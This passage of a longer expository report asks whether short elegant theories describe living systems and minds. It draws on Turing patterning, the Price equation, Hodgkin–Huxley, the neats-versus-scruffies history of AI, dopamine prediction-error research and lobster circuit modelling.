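In the 1980s biologists found what looked like an ideal case of Turing's mechanism. A few hours after a fruit fly lays an egg, certain genes become active in seven stripes, which later guide how the body divides into segments. The stripes are about 40 micrometres apart, very regular, and appear almost at once. Stuart Kauffman and Hans Meinhardt had already proposed Turing-like models of fly segmentation. Mutations in single genes also seemed to alter the pattern across the whole embryo, as expected if a single process made all the stripes. Lacalli (2022), in *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*, recalls taking the stripes as strong circumstantial evidence for a mechanism of Turing's kind.

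Then geneticists found mutations that affected just one stripe, which is hard to explain if all the stripes form in the same way. They learned that separate stretches of DNA control different stripes. One switches on the gene *even-skipped* where the proteins Bicoid and Hunchback are plentiful and two others, Giant and Krüppel, are scarce. Those conditions occur together only in one narrow band, where the second stripe forms. Other stretches respond to other combinations and produce one or two stripes each. The zoologist Akam (1989) called the process inelegant in the title of a paper, *Making stripes inelegantly*. In Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly*, Akam remembers Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, who led the search for the genes involved, complaining that Meinhardt's models had "misled" them for years.

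Turing's equations describe any number of stripes with a few constants, but a biologist describing the fly's stripes has to list the conditions for each one separately.

### Fish and fingers

The theory did better in other animals. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai reported that as a marine angelfish grows, new stripes appear between the old ones and keep the spacing roughly constant, as Turing's equations predict. The equations had the right form, but later work on zebrafish found that the patterns come from interactions between pigment cells and don't require the diffusing chemicals Turing proposed.

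A Turing model's resemblance to a real pattern is, alone, poor evidence for the model. Lacalli writes that a Turing model can in principle produce almost any pattern, so a modeller who is free to adjust it can match a pattern without having found its cause. Utility theory has a similar problem when outcomes can be redescribed until every choice maximises utility. To test Turing's theory properly, biologists had to identify the molecules and interfere with them.

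In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic, James Sharpe and colleagues did this for the digits of mice. The protein Sox9 marks where digits will form in the early paw. In their model, it interacts with two signalling molecules, Bmp and Wnt, to produce alternating bands of digit and gap. Sox9 does not diffuse, and it peaks where Bmp and Wnt signalling is low. This arrangement differs from the activator and inhibitor described above, but the mathematics is of the same family. When the researchers placed beads soaked in Bmp among cultured limb cells, Sox9 rose nearby. Beads soaked in Wnt suppressed it nearby and raised it further away. *LimbNET*, a simulation platform published in 2025, reproduced both effects and the five digits from the 2014 equations.

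Mutant mice provide separate evidence for a Turing system. Mice that lack the gene *Gli3* grow extra digits, and removing certain *Hox* genes as well makes the digits thinner and even more numerous. A Turing system would produce more digits if the spacing between them shrank, whereas a system with a separate instruction for each digit would be more likely to lose digits when damaged.

By 2025 specialists were building on the model. *Single-cell profiling of penta- and tetradactyl mouse limb buds identifies mesenchymal progenitors* lists the Turing system among the things that determine the digits, and *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth* extends it to a network of six components that still makes Turing patterns in simulations. A 2026 review, *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates*, more cautiously presents the model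 as a hypothesis. Even if the model is right, its equations do not account for the whole paw. The 2014 model needs a gradient of another signal, FGF, from the tip of the limb to arrange the digits correctly.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation for evolutionary change in 1970 that biologists still use. Let *z* be a measurable trait of each parent, *w* its number of offspring, and Δ*z* the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, written Δz̄, satisfies

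w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*),

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring, so it measures selection. The last term is the average of *w* times Δ*z*, and it measures how faithfully parents pass the trait on.

Suppose four water fleas, which can reproduce without mating, are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 mm long and have 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. They average 2.3 mm in length and one offspring each. The average of *w* × *z* is (0 + 2.2 + 2.4 + 5.2) / 4 = 2.45, so the covariance is 2.45 − 2.30 = 0.15. If food has become scarcer and each offspring is 0.05 mm shorter than its mother, the last term is −0.05, so the average length should rise by 0.10 mm. The offspring measure 2.15, 2.35, 2.55 and 2.55 mm, which gives the predicted average of 2.40 mm.

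The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so no observation can contradict it. It holds for genes, languages and firms as well as water fleas, provided someone can say which offspring belong to which parent. It doesn't explain why long water fleas have more offspring or predict whether they will in the next generation, so biologists have to measure both terms again or add assumptions about them. This is compatible with Richard Ngo's remark that no equation captures fitness, since the fitness values in the Price equation come from offspring that somebody has already counted.

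Such an identity can still clarify an argument. Price and William Hamilton used the equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them. An animal that helps others may leave fewer offspring than its neighbours in the same group, while groups with many helpers grow faster than the rest. The equation shows exactly how large the difference in growth between groups must be for helping to spread. By the tests set out at the start of this report, it has few principles and an enormous range, but it makes no predictions on its own.

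### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did better on prediction. In 1952, the year of Turing's paper, they published equations for the nerve impulse, a brief spike of voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. Their main equation is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

V is the voltage across the fibre's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current that the experimenter supplies. The other three terms are currents of sodium, of potassium, and of everything else that leaks through. Each is a conductance, *g*, multiplied by the distance of the voltage from the level E at which that current would stop. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how open the membrane is. Each follows an equation of the form

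dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n,

where α and β are opening and closing rates that depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises a little, *m* increases quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage down.

Hodgkin and Huxley worked with a very thick nerve fibre from the squid. They used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage at one level after another, measured the currents, and chose rates for their equations that fitted those currents. Then they calculated what would happen if the voltage could change freely. The equations produced an impulse of about the right shape, which travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. An error of 11% is impressive because they had not used any measurement of a travelling impulse to set the rates.

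Hodgkin and Huxley's theory does not determine the conductances or the rates, which have to be measured. They chose the powers of *m* and *n* to fit the curves, and warned that the fit was not evidence for the molecular mechanism they had in mind. Other neurons have different channels, so people who model them keep the form of the equations but have to measure again. Someone who knew all these numbers for every neuron in a brain would still not know what the animal wanted.

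### Why some theories lasted

The comma-free code was an attempt to deduce a particular fact, the genetic code, from a general principle. Hodgkin and Huxley instead used experiments to measure the parts and deduced how those parts behave together. Similarly, the equations in the theory of digits explain why digits alternate with gaps, but biologists had to find out which molecules were involved. Expected utility theory also has this form, because it combines beliefs and values that someone has to supply.

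A theory is safer when it leaves more to measurement, but the Price equation leaves so much that it makes no predictions on its own. A theory also needs to get something right that was not built into it. The comma-free code's one success was to produce the number of amino acids, 20, which was already known. Hodgkin and Huxley's model correctly predicted the speed of the nerve impulse, and Crick's 1961 triplet theory correctly predicted the behavior of 28 mutant viruses.

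Lacalli proposes a deeper explanation for the difference between flies and fish. In a Turing system, feedback amplifies one pattern and suppresses random errors while the pattern is forming, so equations for that process can explain the result. In the fly, much of the error correction happened over many past generations, as flies with unreliable stripes left fewer descendants and the survivors' DNA accumulated fixes. Equations for the embryo have to take those fixes as given. On this view, we should expect elegance where patterns organise themselves in real time and inelegance where past selection corrected the errors.

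The genetic code fits the proposal, because its table is a product of early evolution that cells now only apply. The nerve impulse also fits if we consider its equations and constants separately. The short equations describe how currents interact in the present, and the measured constants reflect how the channels evolved. Beetles and other insects that develop in an older way also support the proposal. They form segments one after another, using molecular clocks and moving waves, and biologists think the fly's ancestors did the same. Lacalli suggests that abandoning this method let fly embryos develop faster, which matters for larvae competing for rotting fruit.

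Digits are a harder case, because selection shaped them as well. Evolution tuned the *Hox* genes and the FGF gradient that make a Turing system produce five digits, so a paw is partly self-organised and partly the result of inherited adjustments, as most organs probably are. Biologists also risk circular reasoning if they credit selection only after failing to find a short equation. To avoid this, they would have to classify a case before knowing whether one exists. Lacalli's account allows this to some extent. It implies that animals under pressure to develop quickly should rely more on stored instructions, and that plants, in which growth takes longer than patterning, should more often keep the older self-organising mechanisms.

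Trained neural networks have both aspects. Training happens in real time, while the finished network, like the fly's DNA, stores the results of a long process of correction. If the proposal carried over to neural networks, short laws would be more likely to describe training than the contents of the network. But this is only an analogy, and training differs from natural selection in many ways.

### Choosing the examples

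The success rate of elegant theories of living things depends on which earlier theories are counted. Any new theory belongs to many classes of earlier ones, with different success rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. The examples above include three failures (the diamond code, the comma-free code and Turing's theory applied to flies) and three successes (Turing's theory applied to digits, the Price equation and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations), a success rate of 50%. Counting the two codes as one episode and excluding the fly as a misapplication of a good theory gives three successes out of four. Leaving out the Price equation instead, because it predicts nothing, gives two out of five.

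All three counts use the same facts, and the list is not a fair sample. Writers remember the comma-free code because it was beautiful and wrong, and textbooks keep the equations that worked, but hundreds of less memorable models are forgotten. A sceptic about theories of mind can cite the fly, and an optimist can answer with the nerve impulse, or with the abandonment of vitalism, the belief that living things need a special force. Opinions of a single theory also change over time. In 1989 Turing's theory looked like a warning against mathematics in biology, but Akam has since said that fly biologists were "unfairly negative" about modelling.

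An analogy is more useful when it suggests what to look for. The telling evidence was a mutation that changed one stripe but not the others in the fly, and one that changed the spacing of all the digits together in the paw. Researchers can run the same test on a mind or a trained network by altering one part and checking whether a single ability or preference changes, or many change together.

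## Neats and scruffies in artificial intelligence, 1970s to 2019

AI researchers, unlike biologists, have to build the systems they study, so they had to decide whether to look for general principles of thought or to start writing programs that did particular things. By the late 1970s they called the first camp, which mostly took its principles from logic, the "neats" and the second the "scruffies". Abelson (1981) put the names into print in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* and credited them to an "unnamed but easily guessable colleague", whom the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) identified as Roger Schank.

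John McCarthy was the leading neat. In 1958 he proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose actions by proof. For example, it would prove that it could get to the airport by walking to the car and driving, given that it was at a desk at home, the car was also at home, and the airport was within driving distance. Nils Nilsson of the research institute SRI defended this approach in a 1983 presidential address, arguing that programs should hold much of their knowledge in a form close to logic. AI Magazine (1983) printed the address next to an article subtitled "Up Against the Wall, Logic Imperialists!"

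At Yale, Schank and Abelson wrote programs that understood simple stories using scripts, which are stereotyped sequences of events. A restaurant script lists entering, ordering, eating and paying, so a program that reads that John ordered lobster and left a large tip can infer that he ate. Abelson admitted that the method was loose. A prankster could have written a script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier, and one of the Yale programs would have accepted it. Abelson wanted to start from realistic problems and tidy up afterwards, because people who start from a formalism tend to study only what fits it. In the 1950s, anthropologists found that a few components, such as sex and generation, exactly describe the words for relatives in many societies. They hoped to analyse the rest of culture the same way, but found very little else so orderly except pronouns.

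In *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), an online exchange among researchers, the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalls that Stanford was mostly neat and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mostly scruffy. There were exceptions at both, and some people wanted to combine the approaches. *Pluralizing Logics*, a historian's account, describes several attempts to do so in the 1970s and 1980s.

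### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, who led much of the work at MIT, gave the scruffy view its fullest defence in the book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." Minsky thought a mind consists of many small agents, each too simple to be intelligent, which use one another without understanding how the others work.

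In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued that common sense requires several formats for representing knowledge. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall what handing something over feels like, and make assumptions about why Mary did it. A format that suits one of these tasks suits the others badly, and a mind with several formats can switch when one fails. Rules that seem general in a small domain also acquire exceptions as the domain grows. Minsky concluded that researchers should look to biology rather than physics, because the brain consists of thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky compared the brain to perhaps a hundred different sorts of computer and expected no "compact description" of all its processes.

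The evolutionary part of this argument concerns how brains came about, so it doesn't show that every mind must be built that way. Sloman has an argument that would apply to designed minds too. An agent that must act quickly has to store its conclusions instead of deriving them each time. Some will rest on mistakes, and when the agent discovers a mistake, it can't trace everything it inferred from that mistake. It has to patch the consequences as they cause trouble, and the patches accumulate. Sloman, who would have preferred neat systems, called this a neat theory of why working minds are scruffy. It implies that real agents will contain some mess, but it doesn't establish how much.

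### The Yale shooting problem

Neats knew that ordinary logic can't capture some common-sense reasoning, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But a student who expects to meet an adviser on Thursday, as usual, drops that belief on hearing that the adviser will be out of town. Around 1980, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a reasoner can draw conclusions by default and withdraw them later.

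They hoped these logics would solve the frame problem, which is that a description of what an event changes does not imply what it leaves alone. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, logic alone can't establish that he is still awake. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, a programmer might need thousands of axioms stating that nothing happens. McCarthy proposed to replace them with one:

T(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬AB(*f*, *e*, *s*) → T(*f*, RESULT(*e*, *s*)).

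In words, if fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and event *e* is not abnormal in its effect on *f* there, then *f* is still true after *e*. McCarthy added a general rule, circumscription, that minimizes abnormalities. It rules out any history that fits the axioms if another such history has only a strict subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every remaining history.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a simple story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Besides McCarthy's axiom, they assumed only that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting a loaded gun kills the person and is therefore abnormal in its effect on being alive. Everyone expects the person to die, but two histories survive circumscription:

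| Situation | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Every history has at least one abnormality. If nothing abnormal happened before the shot, the person would still be alive and the gun still loaded, so the shot itself would be abnormal. Each history in the table has only one abnormality, so neither set of abnormalities can be made smaller, and circumscription keeps both histories. The only conclusion about the person is that they end up alive or dead.

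Reasoning backwards in time produces the unexpected history. Being alive normally persists, so one can assume that the person survives the shot. Then the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. People assume by default that earlier events determine later ones, but the axioms don't express this assumption. Hanks and McDermott found the same fault in Reiter's logic and in the one McDermott had helped to invent. In 1987 McDermott publicly abandoned the project of basing AI on logic.

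Yoav Shoham repaired the example by preferring histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which rules out the gun unloading itself. Vladimir Lifschitz generalised circumscription so that the user can specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott replied that this gave up the original hope of a simple rule that works for any problem, since people now had to know the right answer before choosing an ordering that produced it. Henry Kautz pointed out that the preference for late abnormalities also fails on other problems. If a driver parks in the morning and finds the car gone in the evening, the preference implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

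By 1989 there had been so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could contribute, before adding their own. They proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. In 1991 Reiter found a solution for many such cases in ordinary logic, by writing one axiom for each fact that lists everything able to change it. For the gun, this could be

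loaded after *e* ⟺ *e* is loading, or (loaded before *e*, and *e* is not unloading).

Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun stays loaded, and a similar axiom for being alive implies that the person dies. So the neats solved the problem they had set themselves. But Reiter's method works only if the programmer can list every relevant cause, including the possibility that a thief unloads the gun, so someone still has to supply an enormous amount of knowledge.

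### Hand-written knowledge

In the 1970s a group at Stanford wrote MYCIN, an "expert system" that recommended antibiotics using about 500 if-then rules obtained from doctors. In a 1979 trial, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Another expert system, XCON, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and saved the company an estimated $25 million a year.

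Such systems were hard to extend. When one failed, the programmer added a rule, and Minsky observed that each new rule was more likely than the last to interact unexpectedly with the others. The number of pairs that might conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, so 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs and 10,000 rules form about 50 million. XCON grew from under a thousand rules to many thousands, and its maintainers had to change a large share of them every year as the company's products changed.

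The systems also had no information outside their subject. Douglas Lenat liked to point out that a medical program, told about a rusty car, might diagnose measles. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense these programs lacked. He expected about 250,000 rules to be enough, and hoped Cyc could then learn the rest by reading. By 2017, after over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held more than 24 million assertions, and people were still writing them.

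Cyc found commercial users and can justify its answers step by step, but it never came close to general common sense. Lenat's team wrote its knowledge in formal logic, as a neat would, but had to make it scruffier as it grew. They gave up on keeping all of it consistent and divided it into contexts, so that vampires can exist in the *Dracula* context but not in the biology one. General proof methods were too slow, so they added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. This fits Minsky's expectations, though it may only apply to systems that people write by hand.

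### The victory of the neats

In the late 1980s and 1990s, many researchers turned from rules to probability. MYCIN had handled uncertainty with a makeshift formula. If one rule supported a diagnosis to degree 0.6 and another to degree 0.5, the combined support was 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This exaggerates the evidence if both rules rely on the same symptom. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) showed how to represent such dependencies in a network and calculate with them correctly.

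Speech recognition had already moved in this direction. A statistical recogniser that hears sounds *A* picks the words *W* with the highest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*),

where the first factor measures how well the words fit the sounds and the second how often people say them. Suppose the sounds fit "wreck a nice beach" 1.5 times as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 100 times as often. The recogniser picks "recognise speech", which is about 67 times as probable. The engineers don't need a theory of why people say it more often, because they can estimate the frequency from recordings and text.

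The 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described the trend towards more formal methods as a "victory of the neats". Theorems contributed to this trend, but *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) emphasises the role of benchmarking, in which researchers compare programs by their scores on a shared test. This is a rather scruffy standard, because a program can score well whether or not its method is elegant.

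Six years later Norvig sounded much less neat. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, argued that language researchers should stop trying to write elegant theories and accept that the subject is complex. Even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

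One such model predicts the next word by looking up how often each word has followed the previous four. The rule fits on one line, but the table of counts that Google published in 2006 listed more than a billion five-word sequences. The neats had won the argument about the form of the rule, but most of the model's knowledge, and so most of its description length, was in the table learned from data.

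### Deep learning and the bitter lesson

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, widened this gap. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights in a contest to label photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another team. The training procedure set the weights by repeating the short step described at the start of this report, and nobody could say what most of the weights were for.

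Neats can point to a neural network's learning rule, which is mathematical, while scruffies can point to the finished network and the trial and error engineers use to set up its training. Sloman noted in 1996 that networks had a basis in neat mathematics but behaved in a scruffy way on hard problems. Russell and Norvig withdrew their verdict in the 2021 edition of their textbook.

Minsky was right in 1990 that neural networks are opaque. He considered this their most serious problem, since nothing outside a network can use the knowledge in its weights, and researchers are still working on it. He also expected networks without much built-in structure to fail on larger problems, and thought them badly suited to parsing and reasoning, but large networks have since learned to do both. He granted that one huge network might in principle learn everything, since evolution produced the brain through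 a single great search, but he thought the scale of that search put it out of reach. A much smaller search worked once computers became fast enough.

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that the same pattern had recurred in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers first built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, later overtook this approach. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

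Sutton's four cases favour his argument, and people had contributed more to the winning systems than his essay suggests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that image networks depend on convolution, which human engineers built in so that a network treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. But in 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network without convolution does worse than one with it when trained on about a million images and better when trained on hundreds of millions, as Sutton would predict.

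Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. This combines a neat view of learning with a scruffy view of what minds learn, and the historical evidence supports the neat view of learning much better than the scruffy view of what is learned. Hand-built theories of vision lost to learned ones, which shows that the hand-built theories were incomplete or wrong. The winning networks may still contain simple structure, and researchers can find out only by looking inside them.

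Much of a network's complexity may come from its data. The network that taught itself chess can be reproduced from its code and random starting numbers, but reproducing one that learned from human writing also requires that writing, with everything people have put into it. So there might be a short theory of how networks learn even if there is no short theory of what a particular network has learned.

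## One principle or many mechanisms in the brain, 1997 to 2026

Sutton's combination of a simple learning rule and complicated contents has a counterpart in neuroscience. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that lets a computer program learn to predict rewards. A decade later, neuroscientists noticed that certain cells in monkeys' brains behave much like one of the algorithm's variables. This is probably the best evidence that a short equation describes part of how animals learn what to pursue.

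The algorithm estimates a value V(*s*) for each situation *s*, which is the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it computes

δ = *r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*),

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *s* is the situation before the step, *s′* is the situation after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive if things went better than predicted and negative if they went worse. The algorithm then adds a fraction of δ to V(*s*), so the next prediction is slightly better.

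Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then receives juice worth 1, with γ at 0.9. If the fraction is a tenth, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.1 after one trial and 0.19 after two, and approaches 1 with more trials. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays near 0.

| Event | *r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*) | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before any learning | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
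| After learning, the light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 | +0.9 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice does not arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, found this pattern in midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Before training, the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate exactly when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They reacted the same way to apple and juice, as one would expect if they signal the amount of reward and not the kind.

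The algorithm's inventors had drawn on studies of animal learning, but they had not fitted the equation to dopamine neurons, so the match was a real success. The theory also passed a causal test. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts a reward, it normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the reward produces no prediction error. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second cue (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

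### Revisions and rivals

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to substantially improve or abandon the theory behind it. Dopamine neurons are more diverse than the early recordings suggested, and some track movement or other features of a task. Some respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, which should make no difference in an equation that represents reward as a single number. Dopamine also helps animals learn associations that involve no reward.

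In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the prediction error δ should be near 0. Defenders of the prediction-error model can explain these ramps by assuming that estimates of value rise steeply near the goal and remain steep after learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, successive values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give errors of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. But Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that whether ramps appear depends on the time between trials. To fit this result, the prediction-error model needs weaker discounting when trials are close together, while a model in which dopamine tracks value itself needs stronger discounting. Floeder and colleagues know of no principle that would require either.

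Floeder and colleagues prefer a rival theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). On this account, animals mainly look back rather than predict forwards. When a reward arrives, they search for events that preceded it more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks the events that matter.

The two theories disagree about the order in which dopamine signals develop. In the standard equation, the burst at the light and the dip at a missing reward both depend on the value of the light, so they should grow together. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that bursts emerged after an average of 25 trials without the reward, and dips only after 107. This counts against the standard model, though a version in which animals learn the timing of a reward separately might be consistent with the result.

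Other evidence favours prediction errors. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which weaken the association between a cue and the reward it predicts. Rewards that no cue announced weakened it more than rewards that followed a second cue. The equation explains this easily, because unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers an alternative explanation that fits ANCCR. If the animals treat both cues as the same kind of event, every announced reward still follows that kind of event, which protects the original association.

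There is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons signal some kind of error, but much weaker evidence for the original, cleaner idea that they all broadcast the same number.

### A common currency

To calculate δ, a brain needs to measure juice, warmth and safety on one scale. A utility function also requires a single scale, and around 2000 some neuroscientists began to look for one in the brain.

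Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known evidence in 2006. They recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The choices revealed an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of juice A and three of juice B, for example, A was worth three times as much per drop. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the offers. Others tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, so they responded about equally to one drop of A and three drops of B. A third group signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. The neurons' responses did not depend on whether an offer appeared on the left or the right.

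Stimulation experiments suggest that these neurons affect choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that electrically stimulating the region changed which juice monkeys preferred. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that a weak current disrupted the comparison of offers without changing the value of either.

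Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally compute economic values. They define an economic value as a single number for each item, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. Experimenters infer values from choices, so anything that influences choices, such as attention, will correlate with the inferred values. A neuron that tracks attention can therefore appear to encode value. In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These neurons may have signalled a preference that resulted from comparing the two rewards, rather than a value used to compare them. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses in 2008, but Hayden and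 Niv argue that most of the evidence points the other way.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, then two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

An animal can also choose well without assigning values to its options. Some learning algorithms use prediction errors to strengthen or weaken the tendency to perform each action. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such an algorithm may end with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has found a best action, but nobody could recover the four amounts from those numbers. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found signs of this in people. Their participants learned which of two options brought more rewards and which of two others brought fewer punishments. Later, given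 a choice between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. They seem to have remembered which option was better in each pair rather than what each was worth.

Experiments on rats give Hayden and Niv some support. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports one such experiment, and recordings suggest that value signals in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex help it learn but do not directly drive its choices. Rats may differ from monkeys in this respect, so these experiments do not refute the stimulation results. Those results show that the region matters for choice, but not that its neurons use a common scale.

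Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values when necessary, and that learning algorithms require some common measure of reward. A brain could therefore use a common scale to learn but not to choose. They also discuss an older proposal by psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people construct preferences when asked for them. If so, even a perfect brain scanner might not reveal a stored utility function.

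### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even where neuroscientists agree about what a circuit does, they may not find a single account of how its parts do it. Lobsters and crabs have a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire one after another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three Hodgkin-Huxley model neurons. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, and gave each of the seven connections five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. The combinations gave 20,250,000 different circuits.

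About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 fell within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included every combination of the model neurons and every tested strength for all but one of the connections. That connection, from the second neuron to the third, was nearly always weak. In a group of 633 circuits whose features were all within 10% of a reference circuit's, most connections still varied over the full range.

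A theory of the circuit's function can thus be short, giving only the order and timing of the bursts, and still hold for every healthy lobster. A theory of the parts can't give one correct value for each connection, because there isn't one. Averaging over many animals wouldn't help, since Marder's group had already shown that a model neuron built from the average properties of several working versions may not behave like any of them. But 98% of the circuits failed, so the parts are far from arbitrary. A good theory of the parts would describe which combinations work, and researchers have made some progress on this. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examined 100 models with similar rhythms and found that they tolerate changes in the connections better than changes in the neurons themselves.

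Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can reveal how real animals are built. Prinz and colleagues could cite measurements of real neurons showing that the density of a given channel varies several-fold between animals. Later modellers found that parameters could also vary widely in a different kind of simulation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their permitted range, though the circuits all fired in the same order.

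The short theory of a circuit's function holds only over a limited range of conditions. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that injecting a current can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical. Someone who knew only the normal rhythm could not predict how a particular lobster's circuit would respond to the current. Guarantees about how a system will behave in unusual conditions therefore require some knowledge of its parts.

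### A microprocessor under the microscope

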